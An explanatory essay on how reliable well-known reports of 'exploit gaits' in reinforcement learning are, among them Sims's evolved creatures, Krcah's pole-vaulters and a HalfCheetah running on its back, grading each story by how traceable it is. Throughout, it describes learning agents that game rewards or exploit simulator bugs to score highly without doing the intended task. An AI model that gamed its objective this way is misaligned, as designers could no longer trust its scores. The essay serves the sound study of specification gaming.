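# Where reports of exploit gaits in reinforcement learning come from, and how far they can be trusted

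## Exploit gaits and what makes a report traceable

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. An exploit gait is a way of moving that earns a simulated body a high score through a gap in the reward or a fault in the simulated physics, rather than by moving as the designer intended.

The plainest candidate for an exploit gait comes from *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, in which Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared eight learning algorithms on 31 simulated control tasks. When they watched the two-legged walkers they had trained with REINFORCE, one of the older algorithms, they saw that these tended to jump forward and fall over instead of walking. A leap gains forward speed immediately, and the fall comes only afterwards. This sounds like cheating, but deciding whether it is an exploit gait requires some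 further concepts.

### How a simulated body learns to move

A simulated body is a set of rigid parts connected by motorized hinges. The policy, usually a neural network, turns what the body senses (joint angles, speeds, the height of the torso) into a torque for each motor. A physics engine calculates how every part accelerates under the torques and other forces, including the push of the ground on whatever touches it. It then moves the whole state forward by a short fixed interval, the time step. The *Simulation* page of the documentation for MuJoCo, one of the standard engines, describes this cycle. Several time steps usually pass between actions. After each action, the task code computes the reward, a single number. The loop repeats until the body reaches a state that ends the attempt, called an episode, or time runs out.

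Training changes the policy so that the expected total reward goes up. Duan and colleagues write that total as

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ the state of the body at step $t$, $a_t$ the torques, $r$ the reward, $T$ the length of the episode, and $\gamma$ a discount of at most 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The designer's intention appears in this formula only as far as $r$ captures it.

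The network starts from random weights, the policy tries random variations, and the body begins each episode in a slightly different pose. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and changing only the seed can change the gait. Some of the older stories involve an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and random variation, whereas most reinforcement learning updates one agent from its own experience. The body, the engine and the score play the same roles in both methods.

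The relevant engines are Box2D, which simulates two-dimensional worlds, and Bullet and MuJoCo (short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), which simulate three-dimensional ones. Most researchers use an engine through a ready-made collection of tasks. The best known is Gym, which OpenAI released in 2016. The white paper *OpenAI Gym* (2016) describes varied tasks with a common interface, and a website where users could post their scores. Gym has had no maintainer since 2022. Its successor is Gymnasium, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe in *Gymnasium* (2024) as the updated version of the same library. Gymnasium belongs to the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit launched in October 2022 to maintain open-source reinforcement learning software.

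Three of the bodies in Gymnasium appear in a large share of locomotion research. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with a torso and a head. Walker2d is a flat biped, and Humanoid is a three-dimensional figure with arms. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, *Walker2D* and *Humanoid* pages give these defaults for the current version, v5:

| Body | Motors | Reward per action | What ends an episode early | Time between actions |
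|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6 | forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of squared torques) | nothing | 0.05 s |
| Walker2d | 6 | 1 for staying upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of squared torques) | torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or a lean of more than 1 radian (57°) | 0.008 s |
| Humanoid | 17 | 5 for staying up + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of squared torques) − a cost for hard contacts | torso height outside 1.0–2.0 m | 0.015 s |

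HalfCheetah's torque settings run from −1 to 1, so full effort on all six motors incurs a penalty of 0.6 per action, and the total reward is still positive at any forward speed above 0.6 metres per second. Neither its reward nor its rule for ending an episode depends on posture. A Humanoid that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 actions collects about 5,000 points, as many as the speed term alone would give it for moving at four metres per second.

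### Loopholes, simulator exploits and local optima

Retellings tend to merge three quite different things. The examples that follow are invented, to keep them clean.

The first case is a reward loophole, a gap between what the reward measures and what the designer wanted. For example, a designer who wants a biped to walk might give it a point each time a foot touches the ground. The biped instead stands on one leg and taps the other heel repeatedly. The simulated physics is correct, and a real robot could do the same.

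A simulator exploit gains reward from an error in the physics. Suppose the reward is forward speed, which is sensible, but the physics engine checks for collisions only once per time step. A foot that comes down fast is already inside the floor at the next check, and the engine pushes it out harder than the leg drove it in. A biped that stamps gains extra energy with every stamp and moves faster than its motors could drive it.

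Training can get stuck in a local optimum even when the reward and physics are both sound. Early in training, the biped learns to lean forward and shuffle at a tenth of a metre per second. Walking would score ten times as much, but lifting a foot slightly makes the biped fall over, so every small change to the shuffle lowers the score and training settles there.

Fixing a loophole requires a better reward, and fixing a simulator exploit requires a better simulation. Training may avoid a local optimum with a different algorithm or even a different random seed.

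Specification gaming is a broader term that covers part of this subject. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They count simulator bugs as one class of it because they treat the simulated environment, as well as the reward, as part of the task specification. This suits their purpose of warning about false assumptions of any kind, but it is less help in finding out what happened in a particular run. They also attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. The term therefore excludes local optima, even though a walker stuck in one can look identical on video to a walker exploiting a badly specified task.

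The walker's jump-and-fall, for example, is not an exploit gait by the strict definition, though someone who saw only the clip could understandably report it as one. In Duan and colleagues' results, REINFORCE averaged about 507 points over training on the walker task, while a stronger algorithm, truncated natural policy gradient, averaged about 1,383 under the same reward, which already penalised falling. Duan and colleagues attributed the behaviour to premature convergence to a local optimum, and named two other local optima that can trap a policy early in learning on these tasks: staying put and diving forward slowly.

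Researchers can sort such cases fairly quickly if they have a working copy of the run, but not if they have only an anecdote. Shortening the time step should slow or break a gait that depends on collision errors. Training with other algorithms and seeds can show whether an ordinary walk scores higher. If the physics is sound and the odd gait still wins, the problem is probably in the reward.

### What it takes to repeat a run

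A traceable report first needs the exact version of the task code, because the code contains the reward, the starting pose and the rule for ending an episode. Without it, nobody can tell what a gait was exploiting. A prose description is a poor substitute. For example, the Farama Foundation's Humanoid page gives the engine's time step as 0.001 seconds, then calculates with 0.003 in the same sentence. How the code records the end of an episode also matters. Towers and colleagues separate termination, where the state of the body ends the episode, from truncation, where time runs out; Gym had blurred the two. In their example, a racing car finishes its last lap on course for a crash. If the finish is treated as a termination, the agent isn't penalized for the crash, and the same would be true of a runner that dives across a line.

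By convention, Gymnasium raises a task's version number whenever the task's behaviour changes, so readers can learn a good deal about the task from a label like "HalfCheetah-v5". But users can override the reward weights when they load the task, and an unreported override can create a loophole that the published task lacks.

The body model is a separate file of masses, joints and friction values. If a report doesn't include it, readers may be unable to reproduce a gait that depended on a slippery foot, or to work out why they can't. The version label doesn't reliably identify the model, because Humanoid's model changed at Gym 0.21 but its version labels did not.

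The engine version also matters. According to the MuJoCo documentation, a simulation repeats exactly within one release, but small numerical differences between releases are common. These differences grow as the simulation runs, especially when bodies make contact, as they do repeatedly in walking. With PhysX, a different engine, the hardware matters too. According to Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* page, identical results for rigid bodies are guaranteed only on the same hardware and version. The MuJoCo warning concerns a fixed sequence of torques replayed without feedback. A policy reacts to what the body senses and can correct small deviations, so a robust gait will probably survive an upgrade even though its exact path does not. A gait that exploits a simulator error may not survive, because the upgrade may have removed the error.

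An algorithm's name is not enough to identify what was run, because implementations of the same algorithm can perform differently. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five public implementations of PPO, a widely used training method, on 56 games. Three of them beat human performance in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15%. They also repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of another algorithm, and two of the three outcomes they tested flipped. The PPO comparison used video games, so the size of the gap may differ for walkers, but the causes they found were differences in code that would rarely appear in a paper's method section.

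Settings include the learning rate, network size and length of training. Duan and colleagues searched over a grid of settings for most of their algorithms, and for one they multiplied every reward by 0.1 because training seemed steadier that way. When a report omits such choices, a failed attempt to repeat it is weak evidence against it.

The seed can matter more than any of this, or hardly at all. On a hovering task in *GzDRL* (2026), five runs with the same seed produced identical policy parameters, while five runs with different seeds produced five different policies, whose final scores varied by only about 7%. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two common algorithms on 59 control tasks, including all eleven MuJoCo tasks in Gymnasium, with 100 seeds each. Some of the score distributions were lopsided and some had two peaks. We would expect two peaks if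 some runs found a good way of moving and others got stuck with a bad one, but the study measured scores, not gaits. Strange behavior reported from one run, without a seed, may occur in every run or in one of a hundred.

A seed does not always make a test episode reproducible. In the Bullet tasks of *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the supplied seeds did not restore the same starting states, so every test episode began from a random one.

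A saved policy avoids most of these difficulties. Anyone who has the file can load it into the right task and engine and watch the gait, without needing the algorithm, training settings or training seed. They can also start the policy from many different poses, change the friction, or check whether the body gains energy from nowhere. Without the file, they would have to train again to see the gait, and hope that it reappears. The file is enough to confirm that the gait exists, but not to estimate how often training finds it.

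### Traceability grades

Few of the well-known stories come with all of this, so it helps to grade them by what a reader can still check. The traceability grade has four steps:

- Re-runnable: the code and versions are public, or a saved policy is.
- Documented: someone who saw the behaviour described or filmed it at the time.
- Recollected: someone who saw it described it later, from memory.
- Second-hand: the account comes from someone who did not see it.

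Choosing between grades sometimes takes judgement. Duan and colleagues published their tasks and algorithms, so their falling walker is re-runnable if someone can identify the MuJoCo release they used, and documented if not. Re-runnable reports can also become harder to re-run as their software ages, and public code from 2016 may take days of work to get running. Gymnasium no longer includes versions 0 and 1 of its MuJoCo tasks. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, versions 2 and 3 moved to a separate package in June 2025 because the software they depend on had no maintainer.

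The grade measures how traceable a report is, not whether it is true. An engineer who remembers a robot from twenty years ago may have every detail right, and a second-hand story may be accurate. A run that anyone can repeat may still come with a wrong explanation, such as a caption that attributes the gait to a physics bug when the cause is a reward loophole. Two parts of one report can also deserve different grades. For example, a video made at the time documents that a body slid along the floor, but not why. If the only explanation comes from somebody who never saw the code, that explanation is second-hand.

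## Karl Sims's evolved creatures, 1994

Some of the oldest stories of exploit gaits still told are about simulated animals that Karl Sims published in 1994, while he worked at Thinking Machines Corporation. The animals were made of blocks, and an evolutionary algorithm had bred them to swim, walk and jump. Three stories describe creatures that went wrong: tall ones gained speed by falling over, swimmers drew free energy from twitching, and jumpers shot into the air when they struck two of their own parts together. Many readers now find these stories in the crowd-sourced list of specification gaming examples, which has a separate entry for each. Later accounts cite Sims's 1994 papers for all three, but the papers support only the one about falling.

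### How Sims bred the creatures

Each creature was made of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genes encoded the sizes of the blocks, the types of joint, and a network of small computing units that drove the joints. Some of these units were oscillators, so even a simple network could produce a rhythmic signal. Sims evolved the body and the controller together. An algorithm that trains HalfCheetah can change only the controller, but Sims's algorithm could also reshape the body to exploit a weakness in the score or the simulated physics.

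A typical population had 300 creatures. The program put each one in simulated water or on simulated land for about ten simulated seconds and then scored it. The best fifth survived, and their mutated offspring filled the other 240 places. Runs lasted 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 could produce roughly 24,000 different creatures and took about three hours on a machine with 32 processors. Sims inspected the most successful creatures from each run.

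Sims scored swimming by speed, with extra weight on the last part of the test so that one big push at the start counted for less. He scored walking by horizontal speed, and jumping by how high the lowest part of the creature got above the ground.

### Falling over

A creature can get some horizontal speed by falling over instead of walking. When a rigid pole standing on end topples without slipping, its centre of mass moves horizontally by half the pole's length. Over a ten-second test, a two-metre pole would average 0.1 metres per second and a ten-metre pole 0.5, without any muscles. Selecting for speed therefore partly selects for height. This is a loophole in the reward, because the physics is correct.

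Sims dealt with it in two sentences of his main 1994 paper, which he presented at the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH. He wrote that it can be necessary to prevent land creatures from reaching high speeds by simply falling over, and that he did this with a settling phase. The simulation first ran with no friction and no muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum. Scoring began after that, so an unsteady pole had already fallen by the time its speed counted. (A tower with a wide, flat base would presumably still be standing, but it would then need muscles to tip itself over.)

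Sims also dealt with falling in a second paper from the same year, about contests in which two creatures compete for control of a cube. He called it "inelegant" to win by falling onto the cube. To discourage this, he placed each creature behind a slanting boundary, which forced taller ones to start further back, and let their bodies settle before the contest began. Some creatures still succeeded by reaching out while falling forward and landing on top of the cube.

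The part of the story in which tall creatures won a run comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a much later collection of anecdotes that Sims co-authored. He did not describe such a run in either of the earlier papers. According to the collection, the creatures in Sims's first attempts at land locomotion evolved to be tall and rigid, and some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. The collection includes stills of one such creature and a link to a video.

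The falling story therefore counts as documented, because Sims described the problem and the fix at the time and the later account matches his on both. The experiment cannot be rerun, because the papers describe the design in detail but contain no program code. The somersaults are less well supported, since they appear only in the later account and its pictures.

A comment on an internet forum shows how easily the details shift. The commenter correctly quotes Sims's sentence about falling, then adds from memory that in the first version of the software the winners grew very tall and fell over "towards the target". The commenter has probably merged two experiments, since the cube contests had a target but the walking test did not. The comment does say that its writer only seems to recall this detail, a warning that most retellings leave out.

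Other researchers have seen behaviours similar to the falling trick. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 with a commercial physics engine. When they rewarded creatures for moving their centre of mass, some evolved to start the test folded up and then unfold in one direction. In water, others gave one push and drifted to a halt. Sims's remedy of giving more weight to speed late in the test helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck with one-push swimmers fairly often. Taylor and Massey regarded both behaviours as local optima, because a creature that kept moving would have scored higher. The unfolding is also a reward loophole, since the creature earns points for travel just by changing its shape.

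### Twitching swimmers

The Euler method is the simplest way for a physics engine to calculate motion. It assumes that speed and force stay constant during each time step. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator first used this method, which worked well for typical motion but could accumulate errors when parts moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

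A weight on a spring is enough to show where the energy comes from. If the weight has mass $m$ and the spring has stiffness $k$, an Euler step of length $h$ changes the position $x$ and velocity $v$ as follows:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - \frac{h k}{m}\,x_n$$

For example, a simulation might attach a 1-kilogram weight to a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and use a time step of 0.01 seconds. If the weight is pulled out by 0.1 metres and released from rest, the spring holds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 joules and pulls with a force of 10 newtons. After one step, the weight is moving inwards at 0.1 metres per second, so it has 0.005 joules of kinetic energy. But the method uses the weight's starting speed of zero to calculate its new position, so the weight hasn't moved and the spring still holds 0.5 joules. A real spring would have lost as much energy as the weight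 gained.

Every later step adds energy too. Working through the two formulas, each step multiplies the total energy by $1 + h^2 k/m$, which is 1.01 in this example. The effect grows very quickly as the spring gets stiffer and the weight oscillates faster:

| Spring stiffness | Oscillations per second | Energy gained per step | Energy after one second (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N/m | 0.16 | 0.01% | 1.01 times the original |
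| 100 N/m | 1.6 | 1% | 2.7 times |
| 900 N/m | 4.8 | 9% | about 5,500 times |

This fits the claim that the method worked well for typical motion. Someone watching a slow swimmer would notice nothing wrong, while a fast twitch would propel a creature powerfully. At least in the version Sims published, his creatures also had something like springs in them, because a joint that bent past its limit met a restoring spring force. A small part that rattled against its limits could behave much like the weight in the example.

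Simulated water drag can also become unstable, and small parts are affected first. In Sims's published water model, the drag on a surface is proportional to its area and its speed. Halving a block's dimensions cuts its area to a quarter and its mass to an eighth, so drag slows it twice as quickly. If the simulator applies the drag from the start of a time step for the whole step, a small enough block can lose two and a half times its speed. A block moving forwards at 1 metre per second would then end the step moving backwards at 1.5, and after another step it would be moving forwards at 2.25. The account by Lehman and colleagues is compatible with errors from springs, drag or both.

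The term "Euler method" is a little ambiguous. A common variant calculates the new velocity first and uses that to move the part, which stops the steady growth of energy in the spring example. Anyone trying to recreate the twitching would need to know which variant Sims used, and with what time step.

We can't settle this from the 1994 papers, because Sims was using a different integrator by then. He described a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which samples the forces at several points within each step, estimates its error and adjusts the step length. It usually took between one and five steps per thirtieth of a second. On the stiffest spring in the table, a standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta step would change the energy by about 0.001%, compared with 9% for an Euler step.

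The papers and the later account are consistent, since Lehman and colleagues wrote only that Sims used Euler integration at first. He may well have replaced it because of creatures like these. But the papers that Lehman and colleagues cite for the twitching describe the repaired simulator, so a faithful rebuild from the 1994 description that produced no twitching would not show whether the story is true.

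Sims's papers contain only a general warning about faults in the physics. He wrote that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off errors. He called this "a lazy and often amusing approach for debugging a physical modeling system". The words "often amusing" suggest he was speaking from experience. The same warning appears almost word for word in the paper about the cube contests, but neither version includes an example. The twitching story is therefore a recollection, from an account that Sims co-authored and that was published more than twenty years later.

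### Jumpers that struck themselves

Lehman and colleagues attribute the strange jumping to a separate bug, in the code that detects collisions and pushes the colliding parts apart. When the corners of two parts of the same creature touched in a certain way, an error threw the creature into the air.

A real animal can't lift itself by hitting itself, because its colliding parts push on each other equally hard in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel out for the body as a whole. A faulty engine might give the upper part an upward kick of 5 newton-seconds and the lower part a downward kick of only 2. A creature with a mass of 1 kilogram would then take off at 3 metres per second and rise about 46 centimetres. The engine could also make both kicks equal but too strong, and the creature might still jump by bouncing its lower part off the ground. The phrase "in a certain way" is consistent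 with either error.

This story, unlike the twitching, was going around long before the collection. Witham (1997), in *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, told a version of it in a mailing-list post on Christmas Eve 1997. Another subscriber had described a video of evolving creatures without knowing who made it, and Witham recognised the work. He added that creatures had evolved to exploit a bug by "clacking two parts together", and that this was how Sims found the bug. He gave no source. Two years later the literary scholar Katherine Hayles (1999), in *The Power of Simulation*, told it differently:

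| Account | What the creatures did | What they gained | What was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witham, 1997 | clacked two parts together | momentum | a bug in the physics |
| Hayles, 1999 | hit themselves with limbs like paddles | locomotion | the way the physics defined conservation of momentum |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2020 | touched the corners of two parts together | a leap into the air | collision detection and response |

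These versions can be reconciled, because a bug in collision response can break the conservation of momentum, and a creature that gains momentum this way might use it to travel or to jump. All three versions describe a creature that gains motion by striking itself, which makes it unlikely that anyone made up the story for the 2018 preprint of the collection. But the versions may not be independent, since Witham and Hayles could both have heard the story from people who had heard it from Sims.

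Hayles's account of the paddles is more doubtful, because Sims's paper mentions paddles only as the limbs of ordinary swimmers, which used them to push against the water. A reader would naturally assume that her account also comes from the paper, since she follows it immediately with a quotation, with a page reference, of Sims's general warning about bugs. Hayles had watched a videotape that Sims made available to her colleague Nicholas Gessler. She also credits Gessler with many of the essay's ideas and says that she could no longer tell which had started as his. She may have seen the paddles on the tape, heard about them from Gessler, or combined the clacking story with the paddling swimmers.

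Elsewhere in the essay, Hayles's details differ from Sims's papers. She reports that exceptionally tall creatures evolved and won the cube by falling on it, but on the page she cites, Sims describes only a rule to discourage this. She correctly explains that taller creatures had to start further back, but in the next paragraph she treats this as a limit on their height. Sims limited the number of parts a creature could have, not its height. These errors matter little to her argument, which is about how people turn simulations into stories, but they make her a poor source for details such as the shape of a limb.

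Film might provide better evidence. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), which runs just over four minutes, shows creatures swimming, walking, jumping, following a light and competing for a cube. Sims's page for the film also links to a video with "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes in which creatures cheated in unexpected ways, and to a 1994 episode of a PBS science programme with additional footage. He doesn't list the ways of cheating. A clip from the time would be enough to show that a creature hit itself and flew upwards, but not why, because a collision bug and a very strong leg might look much the same on screen.

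The clapping story, like the twitching story, is a recollection, but it is better supported, since second-hand versions date back to 1997. Taylor and Massey's rebuilt system couldn't have tested it, because they built their creatures from cylinders with rounded ends, which have no corners. They chose these shapes because the engine could check them for collisions more efficiently.

Taylor and Massey's creatures did find other weaknesses. Some evolved movements with forces and speeds too great for the engine to handle in steps of 0.05 seconds. Numerical errors accumulated until the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey had to count the engine's warnings and stop the test of any creature that produced too many. They concluded that any evolutionary system of this kind would probably need such checks, whichever engine it used. This supports Sims's general warning but is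 not evidence for either of the specific bugs in his simulator.

### What "fact-checked" can cover

The details of the twitching and clapping therefore depend heavily on how Lehman and colleagues compiled their collection. It first appeared in March 2018 as a preprint, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, and then in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Both abstracts describe the collection as "fact-checked".

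The organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose what they called a "greatest hits" selection. The published article has 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, which is why Sims is one.

Sims put his name to a text that describes his own creatures, so he could have corrected another writer's misunderstanding of what happened. He would probably have caught a story like Hayles's paddles, so the twitching and clapping count as recollected rather than second-hand.

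It is a much weaker check on Sims himself. Lehman and colleagues describe no comparison with old code or notes, no second witness and no attempt to rerun anything. For the twitching, the claim to check is Sims's diagnosis that the Euler method caused the speed. He was in a good position to judge this in the early 1990s, and a programmer would probably remember replacing an integrator. But he was recalling it about 24 years later, when he may have been the only person who could have noticed a mistake.

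Lehman and colleagues make a narrower claim at one point, that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That seems right, and surprise is the subject of the article. But an experimenter who reliably reports being surprised by a swimmer may be less reliable about which part of the program was responsible. Because of how Lehman and colleagues chose the stories, nobody can use the collection to estimate how often such things happen. Stories with a clear cause and a good punchline presumably had a better chance of selection than muddled ones.

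They do convincingly explain why the 1994 papers give so little detail. By convention, researchers report only their final, successful experiments, and reviewers often penalize those who report others. Sims had a new method to present and two pages of pictures of creatures that worked. The absence of twitching and clapping from his papers is therefore only weak evidence that they didn't happen.

Some other anecdotes in the collection are specific enough to test. One concerns soft robots that Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have just a few cells, and the steps became so long that the bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out again, and the creatures vibrated their way across the floor.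 Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step. Anyone with a copy of the original simulator could run a tiny creature and look for the vibration. To test the story about Sims's jumpers, even someone with his code would first have to work out which corners have to touch and how.

### Krcah's pole-vaulters

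Peter Krcah, of Charles University in Prague, bred jumping creatures on a different simulation platform, and they used another form of the falling trick. In his first experiments, according to Lehman and colleagues, a creature's score was the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally, though, a tall tower won without moving, because its centre of gravity was already high.

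Krcah then changed the score to measure how high the block that started closest to the ground got during the test. A motionless tower would now score nothing, because its lowest block stayed where it was. But some very tall creatures still appeared, with scores nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the head came down. This lifted the block that had started lowest far above the ground, even though the creature had hardly jumped.

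Sims's 1994 jumping score may already have prevented both tricks. It used the height of the creature's lowest part. If he meant whichever part was lowest at each moment, a tower would score nothing because its base is on the ground, and a pole-vaulter would score very little because its head is close to the ground when its foot is high. If he meant the part that was lowest at the start, his score had the same loophole as Krcah's second score. The first reading is more natural, but his wording allows either.

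Lehman and colleagues cite Krcah's own 2008 paper for this story. Its abstract is about whether a new evolutionary algorithm needs fewer trials than a standard one, rather than this story. But the paper describes the system that evolved the creatures, whereas Sims's papers describe a simulator from which he had already removed the Euler method. Krcah's reference list also includes the manual for ODE, a physics engine that other people can obtain, while Sims's program was custom-built for a supercomputer.

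The pole-vaulting counts as documented because the collection has stills and a video of it. Its explanation also requires much less trust than the explanations for Sims's swimmers and jumpers. Anyone who knows the scoring rule can watch the pole turn over and see why the foot ended up so high, whereas a viewer can't tell from watching a swimmer twitch which integrator the simulation used.

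## HalfCheetah running on its back

One of the best-known videos of reinforcement learning failing shows a HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, moving forward on its back. Alex Irpan, who worked at Google Brain, posted the clip in February 2018 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a blog post about why these methods often fail in practice. He offered it as an example of training that gets stuck. Retelling it as reward hacking, which means exploiting a badly specified reward, reverses his point, because he introduced the clip by writing that reward hacking "is the exception".

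### What Irpan recorded

Irpan says the task is HalfCheetah and the algorithm is an implementation of Normalized Advantage Function (NAF). He doesn't give the task version, seed, settings, training length or score for the clip, and he provides no code or saved policy. He also doesn't say how many other runs there were or what the cheetah did in them.

The task was probably version 1 or 2 of HalfCheetah in Gym. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), which came out the month after Irpan's post, used version 1. According to the Farama Foundation, version 2 moved to a newer interface to the MuJoCo engine. Irpan describes the reward only as the cheetah's velocity, but *GEP-PG* (2018), from the same month as his post, gives the formula that Gymnasium still uses, which includes a penalty for effort. Irpan presumably left the penalty out for brevity.

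The implementation was probably Irpan's own, since he comments that the gait "definitely isn't what I wanted the robot to do". Elsewhere in the post he recalls reimplementing NAF when he joined Google Brain, which took six weeks instead of the two or three he expected because of several software bugs. He doesn't say when he recorded the clip, but if it dates from those weeks, a bug may have contributed to the gait.

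The gait therefore counts as documented, since there is a video from the time. The explanation needs separate treatment.

### Irpan's best guess

NAF trains a network to estimate the total future reward $Q$ that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It restricts the estimate to a simple shape:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a-\mu(s))^{\top} P(s)\,(a-\mu(s))$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the action with the highest value under the network's current estimate, $V(s)$ is that value, and $P(s)$ controls how steeply the estimate falls for other actions. During training the agent usually takes the action $\mu(s)$ with some random noise added. Most of its experience comes from movements close to the ones it already makes, so it can settle into a habit before it has tried anything very different.

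Irpan's explanation has five steps:

1. While moving at random, the policy found that falling forward scored better than standing still.
2. It repeated this until it fell forward consistently.
3. It then found that one large burst of force produced a backflip, which scored slightly more.
4. It repeated the backflip until that became a habit too.
5. Once the cheetah was landing on its back every time, moving forward from there was easier to learn than getting up and running.

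He calls this his "best guess" for what happened during learning, and he explicitly marks the last step as a further guess. Someone with copies of the policy saved at intervals during training could check the order of events by playing them back. If he is right, the cheetah should fall forward under an early copy, flip and then lie still or flail under a later one, and travel on its back only under the last.

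The cheetah's starting position complicates the fifth step. Every episode starts with it on its feet, its torso tilted by at most 0.1 radians (about 6°), so a policy that stops doing the backflip doesn't have to learn to get up. The difficulty may lie more in the fourth step, because a policy that always flips gets very little practice at being upright.

Other experiments make parts of the sequence more plausible. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) describes a policy trained on HalfCheetah-v3 to develop many distinguishable behaviours, with no reward for speed. In attempts lasting 100 actions, or five seconds, it learned forward flips, backflips and even triple backflips. The body can therefore perform the acrobatics in Irpan's third step, although a policy rewarded for variety is much more likely to find them than one rewarded for speed.

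*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a version of the task that labels a cheetah irreversibly stuck once it has turned more than 120°, and keeps it there until the agent requests a reset. The designers had multiplied the torques by five, so they evidently didn't expect extra strength to get the cheetah back on its feet. But being stuck was a rule they wrote into the task, and a trained policy might have managed to get up.

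### Other cheetahs on their backs

Much better support comes from *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, a 2018 ICLR paper in which Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities independently observed the whole gait. They compared different ways of adding randomness to training. On HalfCheetah, every method except their own quickly settled into flipping the cheetah onto its back and wriggling forward. With their method, the cheetah behaved similarly at first and then found a better way to move. The first version of the paper appeared in June 2017, eight months before Irpan's post.

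The standard exploration method adds noise to the torques, which makes the cheetah twitch randomly around its usual movement. Plappert and colleagues instead added noise to the weights of the policy network. The perturbed network responds to a given observation in the same altered way throughout an episode, so the cheetah can try a consistently different gait. For a cheetah that has learned to backflip, this is a more promising way to discover running than random twitches.

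OpenAI's *Better exploration with parameter noise* (2017), a blog post on the same work, reports that HalfCheetah scored around 3,000 after 20 episodes with noise in the weights and around 1,500 with noise in the actions. If each score covers 1,000 actions, the cheetah earned about 3 points per action with weight noise and 1.5 with action noise. The effort penalty takes away at most 0.6 points per action, so its average speed was between 3 and 3.6 metres per second with weight noise and between 1.5 and 2.1 with action noise. The post doesn't link the lower score to a particular gait, but a cheetah wriggling on its back at about the lower speed would fit.

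OpenAI also released code for several algorithms with this kind of noise, including DDPG, the one it benchmarked on simulated bodies. This makes the experiment by Plappert and colleagues easier to re-run than the one in Irpan's clip, provided someone can assemble the 2017 versions of the task and engine.

Designers of later HalfCheetah tasks have taken precautions against flipping. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) rewards forward speed but penalizes flipping and letting the torso drop below a certain height. It uses Gym's unmodified body model but simulates it in steps of 0.025 seconds, where Gym uses 0.01. The penalties suggest that the designers weren't confident that rewarding speed alone would keep the cheetah on its feet, but they don't establish that anyone saw it run on its back.

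Other odd HalfCheetah gaits are easy to confuse with this one. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) reports that the cheetah in Brax, another physics engine, normally moved by "pushing off it back knee" instead of running on its feet as it typically does in MuJoCo. The back knee is the knee of the rear leg, but a hurried reader could take the phrase to mean that the cheetah ran on its back. The gait became more pronounced when the researchers increased the number of physics steps per action. They linked to a video of the default gait, so readers can check which way up the cheetah was.

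### Local optimum or reward hack?

HalfCheetah's reward ignores posture, so moving forward a metre upside down earns as much as doing so on foot, apart from any difference in effort. (Walker2d could never develop this gait under its default rules, because its episodes end when it leans too far.) This is a loophole, because the designer wanted running but the environment rewards any forward movement. Nothing in Irpan's account suggests faulty physics, unlike the separate story of a HalfCheetah run that broke the simulator.

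But Irpan uses "reward hacking" more narrowly, for a clever solution that gets more reward than the one the designer intended. By that definition, the clip shows reward hacking only if the HalfCheetah gets more reward for running on its back than on its feet.

A made-up example shows how a cheetah could end up on its back even if it scores much worse there. Suppose it wriggles along at 2 metres per second, with an effort penalty of 0.4 points per action. It scores 1.6 points per action, or 1,600 per episode. A good upright run at 5 metres per second with the same effort would score 4.6 points per action. To get up, the cheetah needs 20 actions at full effort with no forward movement, and it loses 12 points in penalties.

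| What the cheetah does after landing on its back | Score over 1,000 actions |
|---|---|
| Wriggles forward | 1,600 |
| Gets up and runs well | 4,496 |
| Gets up but can't run, and stands still | −12 |

Getting up would greatly raise the score of a cheetah that could already run. For one that has only practised wriggling on its back, getting up lowers the score, so the training algorithm returns to wriggling. Wriggling is a local optimum, even though a much better gait is available under the same reward.

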